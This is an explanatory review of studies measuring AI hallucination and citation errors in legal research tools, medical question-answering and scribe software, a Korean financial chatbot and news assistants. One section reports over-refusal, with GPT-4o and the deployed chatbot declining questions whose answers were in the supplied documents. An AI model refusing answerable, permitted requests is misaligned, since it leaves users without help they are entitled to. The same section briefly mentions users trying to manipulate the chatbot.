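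Legal search is difficult partly because the user's words may not name the legal issue. One bar exam question asks whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The answer depends on negligence law, but Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. To find relevant material, the tool would have had to identify the issue before it searched.

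The law also varies by place and changes over time. The California case *Arturo D.* once allowed police to search a car for identification documents in some situations. Lexis+ AI described that rule as current and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that overruled it. A decision that overrules a rule usually has to explain it first, so the decision can look highly relevant to a search for the rule and contain text that appears to support it. Lexis+ AI made a similar error about a Missouri law against camping on state land, citing the case in which the state's supreme court struck the law down.

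A legal research tool must also account for which courts can overrule others. The Westlaw tool produced an answer in which the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which a state court has no power to do. Another of its answers accurately described a ruling by a small panel of judges on a federal appeals court, but attributed it to the court's larger "en banc" panel, which had overruled the smaller panel's decision.

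Finally, a court's opinion contains more than its holding, which is the court's ruling on a legal question and the part that can bind later courts. The opinion also contains the facts, both sides' arguments and the rulings of lower courts. In an answer about a case involving the online game *Second Life*, the Westlaw tool wrote that the court had recognised players' intellectual property in what they created, but the passage it cited describes an announcement by the defendant, the game's developer. In several other answers, the tool gave the opposite of the actual holding. Someone who checked only whether similar words appeared in the source could miss all of these errors.

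A safety feature may have caused one type of error in Westlaw's AI tool. Westlaw attaches a red flag to cases that are no longer good law on at least one point, and Magesh and colleagues never saw the tool cite a flagged case. But it sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without a citation. They suspect that the tool generates the text first and adds citations later, leaving out flagged cases. If so, the feature removes the flagged citation, the reader's best clue to an error, from the claims that are most likely to be false.

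### The vendors' claims and replies

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said in February 2024 that RAG reduced hallucinations in the Westlaw tool "to nearly zero". According to Magesh and colleagues, neither company had provided clear evidence for its claim.

The companies also used the word "hallucination" differently. One Thomson Reuters executive appeared to mean only invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another included any answer that sounds plausible but is completely false. LexisNexis's promise was about links, and it holds if each link leads to a real document. A tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would meet that standard, even if the case were irrelevant. Lexis+ AI may not have met it, since a 2024 report described the tool citing cases dated 2025.

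When LexisNexis released the second generation of its tool, it said "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". That promise does not cover whether the text around a link is true or whether the linked case supports it. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool, then granted access after the researchers published their first results, so they tested it later than the others.

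### Fifty-state surveys and a flawed answer key

Both companies now also sell tools for fifty-state surveys, which compare the law on one question across every US state. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested these tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. One type of question asks whether a state's law allows it to deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits. The answer key came from an annual survey that takes attorneys at the US Department of Labor more than six months.

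The researchers also tested STARA, an academic tool for searching statutes. It splits up each state's code but keeps its structure, and adds the definitions and cross-references each provision depends on. A language model then judges whether each provision is relevant. In the table, precision is the share of a tool's "yes" answers that match the key, and recall is the share of the key's "yes" answers that the tool found.

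| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to every question | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Best standard RAG system from an earlier study | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after corrections to the key | 92% | 94% | 89% |

The paper's abstract gives the standard RAG system an accuracy of 70%, not 66%, but it did better than both commercial tools either way.

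Westlaw AI answered "yes" far too often. For example, it claimed that Alaska can deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits, citing real provisions about food stamps and child support that do not allow this. Lexis+ AI instead missed 71% of the laws in the answer key. These omissions may be harder to catch than a false "yes", because they don't come with a source the reader can check.

How a user asks a question also affects the answer. Westlaw AI accepts only 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the context that the other tools received, which may have lowered its score. Lexis+ AI accepts 5,000 characters, but on a sample of 24 questions it changed half its answers when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%.

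The attorneys' survey also contained errors. STARA gave 181 "yes" answers that were wrong according to the answer key. The researchers checked each one against the statutes and found that 135 were right and the attorneys had missed the relevant law. For instance, the survey omitted five states that either let people receive unemployment benefits while they start a business or have laws permitting such a programme. These corrections raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%.

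Many of STARA's remaining errors involved rules that had expired but were still in the statutory code. In one case, it reported a Michigan formula that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000. The benchmark was partly at fault because the question did not specify whether expired rules count.

The 92% cannot fairly be compared with the commercial tools' scores, because the researchers rechecked those tools' errors for only three types of question. On these, 7 of STARA's 9 apparent false positives turned out to be right, compared with 3 of 8 for Lexis+ AI and 5 of 47 for Westlaw AI. A full correction would probably raise Westlaw AI's score somewhat. It could lower Lexis+ AI's score, because a wrong "no" is marked correct wherever the answer key has the same error. The researchers also did not look for laws that both STARA and the attorneys had missed.

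The study is also not independent of STARA, because Daniel Ho of Stanford co-wrote it and helped to develop the tool. Ho also co-wrote the 2024 test of Lexis and Westlaw, so much of the critical evidence about these two companies comes from one research group. Still, STARA outperformed the commercial tools by 19 and 25 percentage points even before the corrections. But it took far longer, at about 3.3 hours for one question across all fifty states, or 50 minutes when running four tasks at once.

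### A comparison with lawyers

*VLAIR* (2025), a report by the AI evaluation company Vals, gives more favourable results. It compares ChatGPT and three specialised legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with lawyers from a US firm. The lawyers had two weeks and could use any research tool without generative AI. Large law firms supplied 200 questions with model answers, and Vals dropped one because of an error. Vals collected the AI answers in July 2025 and removed identifying details. At least two lawyers or law librarians then scored each answer.

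Accuracy counts for 50% of the total score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and clarity and presentation for 10%. The AI products scored 74–78% overall and the lawyers 69%. On accuracy alone, the legal products averaged 80%, the same as ChatGPT, but they scored an average of six points higher on sources.

A tool could score 80% for accuracy even if more than 20% of its answers contained errors. Graders gave each answer up to three points, and an answer with minor factual errors or omissions could still earn two. A tool would average 80% if 80% of its answers earned three points and the rest none, but also if 40% earned three and the other 60%, all flawed, earned two. Magesh and colleagues would have counted any answer with a factual error as a hallucination, so the two studies' figures are compatible despite the apparent gap.

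Each question also came with an instruction such as "Search California primary law", which made the test easier by helping the tools avoid the wrong jurisdiction. Scores still averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's score did not fall. All the participants struggled with the only question that asked for a fifty-state survey. Counsel Stack timed out, and the lawyers and ChatGPT reached the right answer but cited weak sources.

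The lawyers lost many points because their answers were brief. One question asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over non-profit organisations. The lawyers cited the statute and one case without explaining the exceptions, and scored 18%, while the AI products scored 80–100%. The lawyers did better when a question depended on professional context. They understood that a question about a "sponsor" selling through an unlicensed "broker" concerned securities, and scored 100%, while some AI products treated it as a real estate question. The lawyers also had fewer scores of zero than the AI products.

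Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters appears in the results. Vendors had to agree to take part and could withdraw before publication, and some that had signed up for legal research in an earlier report chose not to be included in this one. Vendors that expect a poor result have good reason to stay out, so the scores may overstate how well legal AI products perform as a group. At least one participant is also a Vals customer. The report is good evidence that some AI products can match or beat lawyers on well-specified questions under this scoring system, but it does not give a hallucination rate or show whether Lexis or Westlaw has improved.

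### Citation errors across eight generations of ChatGPT

Many people use a general chatbot for legal work instead of a specialised tool. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl and colleagues (2024) found that general-purpose models hallucinated on 58–82% of legal queries. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) used Westlaw to check 300 case summaries that models had written for the earlier study. Each summary was supposed to give the main holding of a case, and only 42 were free of hallucinations.

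Liu and colleagues also examined whether newer models make fewer errors. They gave 92 drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 in 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The tasks were to draft documents like those in which courts had found fabricated citations. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the team looked up in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases.

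The rate fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for early versions of GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The difference between GPT-5.1 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). GPT-5.1 still did far better than GPT-3.5, so the results show uneven progress. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, which the study does not cover.

Newer models also cite more cases per document, and the cases are less famous. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases. The median case it cited had more than 500 citations by other sources, compared with 105 for one version of GPT-4o. Lesser-known cases take more work to verify, but they do not explain the rise in errors, because GPT-4o cited the most varied cases and had the lowest hallucination rate.

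These are rates per citation, so they look much lower than rates per answer. If errors were independent, a document with ten citations would contain at least one hallucinated citation about 12% of the time at GPT-4o's rate and about 49% of the time at GPT-5.1's. The study also counts only the most obvious errors. A real case with the right name passes even if it does not support the argument. Citing cases that do not support the argument was the most common of the documented errors by Lexis+ AI and Westlaw.

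### Legal warrant as a proposed standard

The legal studies define errors differently, and a single rate can combine very different failures. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, propose judging each important claim by whether it has legal warrant. A claim has warrant if its source exists, supports the claim, applies in the relevant jurisdiction and situation, is current, and has the legal status the answer gives it.

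They write this as a relation W(c, a, k) between a claim c, an authority a and a context k, which includes the place, the date and the stage of the case. The relation can therefore hold in one context and fail in another, even for the same claim and authority. Suppose someone loses a federal civil case and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. If the opponent was a private company, "yes" is right, and Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure supports it. If the opponent was the Department of Veterans Affairs, the next paragraph of the rule allows 60 days. An answer of "30 days" would then be wrong even though it cited a real rule on the right subject, and someone who asked on day 40 might give up with 20 days left.

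The proposal also grades how a system responds. Depending on the question, a good response may be to answer, narrow the claim, ask for a missing fact, warn of a risk, correct a false premise or abstain. A blanket refusal fails if the system could have given a useful answer.

Errors would also count according to the harm they could do:

weighted error rate = total weight of unwarranted claims / total weight of all important claims

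For example, an answer might contain one claim about a filing deadline, weighted 3, and two minor claims, each weighted 1. If only the deadline is wrong, the unweighted error rate is 33% but the weighted rate is 60%. Choosing the weights is partly a value judgment, so Taranukhin and Shwartz want evaluators to set them in advance and report how much the results depend on them.

Much of this is already implicit in the 2024 test, which counted a real but overruled case as misgrounded. The proposal mainly adds a separate record of why a claim failed and credit for answering only the part that the law supports. Lawyers may also disagree about whether a source supports a claim. The proposal includes an "unsettled" label for questions where valid authorities conflict, and a system would lose credit for presenting one side as settled law.

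So far the evidence for the standard is only a demonstration. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote and graded 18 answers to six questions themselves, without testing any real system. All 18 passed a check that their sources were real and on topic, but only seven passed as appropriate responses. The two checks can therefore give different results, but the demonstration doesn't show how often they do in practice. A first benchmark of 250 questions would take an estimated 125–250 hours of expert time. Taranukhin and Shwartz accept that the case for their standard would be weaker if it rarely changed how systems rank or which faults evaluators find.

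## Clinician-graded tests in medicine

Doctors and patients use language models to answer medical questions with cited sources, summarise patient records or consultations, and recommend treatment based on guidelines. What counts as an error depends on the task. A grader checks a cited answer against the cited pages, a summary against the record or consultation, and a recommendation against the guidelines as they apply to that patient.

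In some of these tests clinicians read every sentence, while in others they write the answer key or check a sample of a program's verdicts. The tests suggest that cited sources often do not support medical answers, and that notes written by a model leave out important facts more often than they include invented ones.

### Answers that cite sources

*Generating Medical Errors*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes SourceCheckup, a Stanford method for measuring whether the sources in a medical answer support it. The software generates questions like those people ask on medical forums, collects a model's answers and sources, and splits each answer into statements. An LLM judge then checks each statement against the sources. The judge agreed with the consensus of a group of doctors more often than the doctors agreed with one another. That is encouraging, although a consensus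 is easier to match than a single doctor's opinion because it evens out individual mistakes.

An early version of SourceCheckup tested five leading models on 1,200 questions, covering more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Most of the models struggled to produce relevant sources. *When fluency outpaces provenance* notes that in SourceCheckup's tests, answers with valid links were not always fully supported, even when the model used retrieval. A source that supports a claim may also not suit the patient's situation.

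Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent 3,611 health questions to Google on 16–18 September 2026 and received an AI Overview for 96.4% of them. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark for which doctors wrote separate grading criteria for each question. An open-source program called HallOumi compared the overviews' statements with the pages they cited.

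| Type of statement | Number | Share of all statements |
|---|---|---|
| Cited and supported | 5,735 | 23.8% |
| Cited but not supported | 6,440 | 26.8% |
| Cited, but not every page was readable | 2,618 | 10.9% |
| Factual, with no citation | 4,996 | 20.8% |
| Heading or conversational text | 4,271 | 17.8% |

HallOumi therefore found support for 47.1% of the 12,175 statements it could check. This figure is probably too low. People without medical training checked 100 of its verdicts and disagreed with 19, including 16 where they found support that HallOumi had missed. After correcting for such errors, Agnoli and colleagues estimate that 56.7% of the statements were supported (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). For example, one overview advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages included this advice.

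The rate would look much worse for whole overviews, which averaged about 3.5 checkable statements each. If each statement independently had a 56.7% chance of being supported, only about 14% of overviews would be fully supported. The true share is probably higher, because unsupported statements are likely to cluster in the same overviews.

Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against the doctors' criteria. Its grades agree with doctors' grades slightly better than doctors' grades agree with each other. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness, and their accuracy was unrelated to how well their sources supported them. Overviews without citations scored about the same on the two measures combined as those with citations (40.4% against 39.2%). This may be because Google's model relies mostly on its training, or because it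 writes the answer first and looks for sources afterwards. The study cannot distinguish between the two.

Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, so an accuracy score of 54.2% does not mean that nearly half of the content was false. On a general check for factual errors, 93.4% of overviews passed, but the check missed many problems. For 2,065 questions, the doctors had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, such as advice to test a patient's blood every two weeks when the drug could become toxic within days. Such claims appeared in 22.2% of the overviews, and in 28% of those that had passed the general check.

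### Contradicted claims and errors about drugs

Some researchers count only contradicted claims as hallucinations. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *MedRAGChecker*, do this with software that splits an answer into claims and labels each one as supported, contradicted or neither. On one set of consumer health questions, the software labelled 82.5% of a small medical model's claims as supported and 8.6% as contradicted. Counting the remaining 8.9% as hallucinations too would roughly double the rate.

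The retrieved passages can also be a poor guide to whether a claim is dangerous. Ji and colleagues give the example "Aspirin is safe for children with viral infections", which is false because of the risk of Reye's syndrome, a serious illness. The retrieved passages did not mention the syndrome, and the text checker gave a probability of 0.93 that they supported the claim. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* defines hallucinations as statements that contradict established knowledge, so by its definition the aspirin claim is a hallucination whatever the passages contain.

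To catch such errors, MedRAGChecker also consults a knowledge graph, a database of relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. The graph gave the aspirin claim a plausibility of only 0.05. The software combines the text score p and the graph score s into a final score P:

logit(P) = β × logit(p) + (1 − β) × logit(s), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

The setting β controls how much the text score counts. In the example, P is 0.18, which implies a β of about 0.26, and the software rejects the claim. The software uses the graph score only when p is above 0.7 and s is below 0.3. Otherwise it relies on the text alone, because a graph has gaps and a missing relationship can look like a contradiction. In the paper's main comparison, the measured hallucination rate was 34.2% with a graph that covered 62.7% of the pairs of terms in the claims, and 25.2% with a graph that covered 94.2%.

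MedRAGChecker calculates a separate error rate for claims that link a drug to a disease or a side effect. For the model Meditron3-8B, it labelled 13.5% of all claims as contradicted but 25.7% of these safety-critical ones.

The exact figures are not very reliable. Med42-Llama3-8B has an average hallucination rate of 22.4% across four question sets in one comparison, but rates between 4.7% and 8.6% on the same four sets in another. The software was trained to reproduce GPT-4.1's labels, but it did so poorly for the "contradicted" label, with an F1 score of 41%.

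The human check also has a problem. Two annotators reviewed claims on which the text checker and the combined method had reached opposite verdicts. They reportedly agreed with the combined method 69.8% of the time and with the text checker 63.4%. An annotator can agree with only one of two opposite verdicts, so these figures should not add up to more than 100%. The researchers work at the University of Pittsburgh, and their acknowledgements name no funder.

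### Notes from consultations

An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) tested the drafting step. They gave GPT-4 written transcripts of mock primary care consultations, so the results do not cover speech recognition errors. The study had no funding, but everyone on the team worked for Tortus AI, and the initial prompts came from the company's product.

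The team recruited 50 doctors. For each note, two of them compared it with its transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. A sentence in the note counted as a hallucination if the transcript contained no evidence for it. A clinically relevant sentence in the transcript counted as an omission if the note left it out. The doctors called an error "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

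| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences examined | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |

The notes averaged about 29 sentences, so at a rate of 1.47% per sentence, about 35% of notes would contain at least one hallucination if hallucinations were spread at random. They were most common in the treatment plan section, which often contains instructions for colleagues or the patient. About 30% were negations, where the note denied something clinically relevant.

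The rate is also an average over 18 experiments, most of which varied the instructions or the steps the model followed. In one, the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript, then wrote the note from the list. This produced 54 hallucinated sentences in 25 notes, more than a quarter of the hallucinations across all 18 experiments. Another version produced only three hallucinations and no major omissions. The average also appears to include an experiment in which clinicians wrote the notes. Their notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

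Asgari and colleagues compare their best versions with an earlier estimate of one error and four omissions per human-written note, and conclude that these versions made fewer errors than people do. However, they picked the versions after repeated tests on the same small set of consultations, so the results would probably be worse on new ones. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, doctors' notes scored higher than a model's on a five-point scale, averaging 4.90 against 4.52 for correctness and 4.50 against 4.06 for patient safety.

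### Why a hallucination rate misses omissions

A hallucination rate counts errors among the statements a model makes, so it doesn't count omissions. *Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a question about the drugs a patient was prescribed on leaving hospital. The model lists metoprolol and lisinopril, but the record also includes warfarin and atorvastatin. Both claims in the answer are true and grounded, so its hallucination rate is zero. Yet a doctor who relies on the answer won't know that the patient takes warfarin, which prevents blood clots and can cause serious bleeding.

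To detect omissions, a grader has to start from the record and decide which facts the summary's reader needs. This takes longer than checking the summary alone. Asgari and colleagues emphasise that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, but omissions were so much more common that the notes had more than three major omissions for every major hallucination.

Med-HEAL counts any wrong answer as a hallucination, so its rate includes omissions. Liao and colleagues asked BioMistral-7B, a small medical model, 962 questions about hospital discharge summaries. GPT-4o judged whether each answer contained the same key facts as an answer verified by clinicians. By this standard, 36.2% of the answers were wrong. Some were incomplete or too vague, such as one that described a patient's potassium as "low" when the record gave a figure.

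The share of wrong answers rose from 25.9% when BioMistral received one discharge summary to 61.1% when it received three. This may partly reflect the model's small input limit. Newer models do far better. In a later experiment, Qwen3-8B, about the same size, answered 96.3% of the questions correctly after an adjustment for the judge's errors.

Medical students checked 100 of GPT-4o's verdicts, and their majority vote agreed with 94 of them. The students often disagreed with one another, and each matched the majority on only 80–89 verdicts.

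These differences in definition help explain why published rates for medical summaries vary widely. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, gives a range from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risks to patients.

### Grading errors by severity

A plain hallucination rate gives every error the same weight. Suppose two 50-sentence discharge summaries contain one error each. One gives a drug's dose as 50 mg instead of 5 mg, and the other gives the date of a routine letter as 3 May instead of 2 May. Both have a hallucination rate of 2%, but only the wrong dose is likely to harm the patient.

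Someone with clinical knowledge has to judge how dangerous an error is by considering what the reader would do with the information. Sorting errors by type is not enough, because even a wrong date can be dangerous. If an answer gives the wrong date for a patient's last dose of a blood thinner, a surgeon might operate too soon.

Asgari and colleagues adapted a method used to assess the safety of medical devices. After identifying the major errors, they rated the possible consequences of each on a five-level scale that accounts for how many people could be hurt and how badly. The lowest level is minor harm to one patient who recovers quickly, the second-highest is one death, and the highest is several deaths. They combined this rating with the likelihood of the error, from "very low" (below 1%) to "very high" (above 90%), to estimate the overall risk. By this method, the tenfold overdose would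 rank far above the wrong letter date.

Even an error with a "very low" likelihood rating can affect many notes when many people use a system. An error in 0.5% of notes has this rating, but it would affect 5,000 of every million notes.

HealthBench instead uses points, which doctors assigned to each criterion on a scale from −10 to 10 according to its importance. For instance, an answer loses 8 points if it recommends a double dose of warfarin after a missed one. Answers also earn points for including important information, so omissions lower the score. But a single total can hide a dangerous error, because an answer can make up the 8 points on other criteria.

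### Advice based on guidelines

To give treatment advice, a model has to find the right guideline and apply it to the patient. The questions in the cardiology experiment with claim-by-claim corrections were about the content of guidelines, which is only part of this task.

*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* tested advice on strokes caused by a blocked artery. Six models working alone had average rates of 33.6% for hallucinations and 38.5% for omissions. A system that divided the work among several model-based agents reduced these to 20.6% and 24.5%. In one failed case, the output identified the relevant patient details, but hallucinated content led to the wrong recommendation, so checking only those details would not have caught the error.

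These rates are not comparable with the 1.47% for consultation notes, because the models, definitions, units and tasks all differ.

### Search tools for doctors

OpenEvidence is a medical question-answering tool that, according to the company, an estimated 40% of US doctors use. *OpenEvidence*, a review of the product, cites co-founder Daniel Nadler as saying that the tool was trained on sources such as US government health agencies and licensed medical journals. Two studies from June 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether it is better than general-purpose models.

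*General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) compared two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the general models scored 90.2–97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, according to TechTarget. The general models also did better on HealthBench and on 100 real questions from doctors. Twelve clinicians reviewed the answers to the doctors' questions without knowing which system had written them.

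Both companies objected. According to Spichak (2026), a correspondent for the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, Nadler complained of an "obvious data contamination issue", which usually means that models saw test questions in training. UpToDate criticised the small sample and the lack of a rigorous clinical standard for correct answers.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found that doctors preferred OpenEvidence. They took 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence and showed 149 doctors pairs of anonymous answers to questions in their own specialty. The other answers came from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search. The main measure was:

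win difference = (wins − losses) / number of comparisons

OpenEvidence had a win difference of 24.7 percentage points for accuracy, compared with −1.5 for Claude, −2.1 for Gemini and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. Many comparisons were ties. Doctors rated OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%.

GPT-5.5's answer was usually the shorter of the two, which probably hurt its score. When its answer was the longer one, its win difference for accuracy was about zero. OpenEvidence's biggest lead, 38.8 points, was in source quality, but the doctors in the main analysis saw no citations and could judge only the sources mentioned in the text.

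OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, carried it out and paid the participating doctors, although none of the paper's authors is affiliated with the company. It emailed 12,000 doctors, and only 1.8% responded. Doctors who did not use OpenEvidence also preferred its answers, as did doctors who rated answers to HealthBench questions, so user loyalty and familiar questions are unlikely to explain the whole result.

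Feng and colleagues suggest that the two studies may disagree because of their questions and grading methods. Vishwanath and colleagues took their real questions from a hospital version of ChatGPT and had reviewers score each answer separately. In both studies, the real questions had originally been put to the type of tool that scored higher. Doctors may ask each tool the kinds of question it handles well, so a hospital would learn more from testing both types on its own doctors' questions.

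Exam scores and preferences don't measure hallucination rates. A doctor can prefer the better of two answers when both contain an error, or when neither does. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries judged about 88% of OpenEvidence's searches "completely" or "almost entirely" accurate, but an almost entirely accurate answer may still contain a false claim. The raters were also the study's authors, and they made only 80 evaluations. Spichak reports that there is still too little independent evidence on whether such tools improve patients' health.

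## Errors observed in deployed systems

Benchmarks and graded tests use questions that researchers chose, whereas records of real use show which errors people encounter and what happens when nobody catches them in time. Calculating an error rate from such a record requires the total number of outputs checked, including the correct ones. That total is available for a field test of a Korean financial chatbot and a study of news assistants, but not for the best-known record of AI errors, a register of court cases.

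### A financial chatbot in Korea

*K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports on an internal field test of a RAG chatbot that a Korean company had already deployed for financial services. Human assessors evaluated 2,265 of its responses and flagged 960 as errors. Besides hallucinations, these included answers that needed trimming, answers based on outdated documents, and poor handling of users' attempts to manipulate the chatbot. Finance experts then inspected 434 of the flagged responses and confirmed that 224 were hallucinations.

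The team estimates that 21.9% of all responses contained a hallucination. The calculation is:

224 / 434 = 51.6% of inspected errors

51.6% × 960 ≈ 495 hallucinations among all flagged responses

495 / 2,265 ≈ 21.9%

This estimate assumes that the 434 inspected responses were typical of all 960. If they were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 1.5 percentage points. But if the inspectors started with the most suspicious cases, the estimate is too high. The 224 confirmed cases alone make up 9.9% of all responses, and if every uninspected error were also a hallucination, the rate would be 33.1%.

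The estimate also assumes that the 1,305 unflagged responses contained no hallucinations. If the assessors missed hallucinations in 5% of them, the overall rate would be about 25%.

The definition matters too, because Cho and colleagues count some responses that contain no false or unsupported statement.

| Type of hallucination | Confirmed cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adds details or opinions that the documents do not support | 82 | 36.6% |
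| Answers although the documents do not contain the answer | 65 | 29.0% |
| Contradicts the documents or the earlier conversation | 45 | 20.1% |
| Does not address the question | 21 | 9.4% |
| Declines although the documents contain the answer | 11 | 4.9% |

The estimate falls to 18.8% without the last two types. Answers that faithfully repeat an outdated document appear to be a separate category of error, so the share of responses that would mislead a customer could be higher than either figure.

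In the team's laboratory test, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered 404 questions using passages that the researchers had selected, and an LLM judge graded the answers. Two thirds of the errors were unnecessary refusals, nearly all by GPT-4o. Only 4.3% of the responses contradicted the passages, added unsupported material or missed the point of the question, compared with an estimated 14% in the deployed service. Differences in the models, questions and graders may all have contributed to this gap. A developer relying on the laboratory results would have overestimated refusals and underestimated invented details.

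K-FinHallu is mainly a benchmark for hallucination detectors, and the field test shows why the error rate in actual use matters for them. The benchmark contains 808 dialogues, half of them with a planted hallucination. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best balance of any general-purpose model, catching 84% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagging about 11% of the faithful responses, so 88% of its alarms in the benchmark were correct. But if a service hallucinated in 21.9% of responses, the same detection rates would produce about 184 correct alarms and 87 false ones per 1,000 responses, so only 68% of the alarms would be correct. About 35 hallucinations would go undetected.

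### News assistants

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, all of which the public can use for free. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes the study, which involved 22 broadcasters from 18 countries working in 14 languages.

The broadcasters asked each assistant 30 questions based on what their audiences search for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". They did not choose questions to provoke mistakes. They collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, and 271 journalists rated them without knowing which assistant had written each one. Percentages are out of 2,709 answers.

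The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and at least a minor problem in 81%. An accuracy problem counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader. Significant sourcing problems affected 31% of the answers, accuracy problems 20%, and missing context 14%.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
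| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The 45% includes answers with significant sourcing problems, so it is not a hallucination rate. An answer could have such a problem because it cited no source, as with the 42% of Gemini's answers that had no link to a specific page. Gemini also raised the average considerably, and the rate for the other three assistants together was about 34%. The accuracy figures are the closest to a rate of false statements, and they varied much less between assistants, with significant problems in 18–22% of answers.

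The wording of the questions may have made sourcing look worse. Each began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few users would include. Gemini made a wrong or unverifiable claim about its sources in 54% of its answers. For example, it attributed an explanation of the Los Angeles fires to CBC News, the Canadian broadcaster, but none of its five links led to CBC. The EBU suspects that Gemini was responding to the instruction by naming the broadcaster without using its material.

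Many of the factual errors involved outdated information. Copilot named Francis as the current Pope in an answer that also gave the date of his death. In another answer, it said that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, a claim supported by the BBC article it cited, but the article was from 2006 and almost 20 years out of date. Answers about fast-changing stories had the most problems. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

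Of the 1,053 answers with a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with the quotation's accuracy. Perplexity's answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham contained three invented or altered quotations, one of them attributed to the city council.

The assistants declined only 17 of 3,113 questions, which included extra questions on local news. The EBU also cites NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. NewsGuard found that chatbots declined 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later. These findings are consistent with Kalai and colleagues' argument that developers reward models for guessing, although better search tools would also reduce refusals.

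The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome, because assistants compete with them for readers and they want regulators to act. However, project teams checked for clear evidence of every significant problem the journalists recorded. That would have removed some unfair ratings, but it would not have found problems the journalists overlooked.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and its own results were better in the second round. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237, too large a change to be due to chance alone. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance. Differences between the rounds could also have affected the results. The second was easier because it had fewer questions about breaking news, but it used free versions of the assistants, while the first used paid versions of some.

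The EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The study behind the figure tested products from a year earlier, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o. The same article reports that 10% of people in a large international survey now use chatbots for news.

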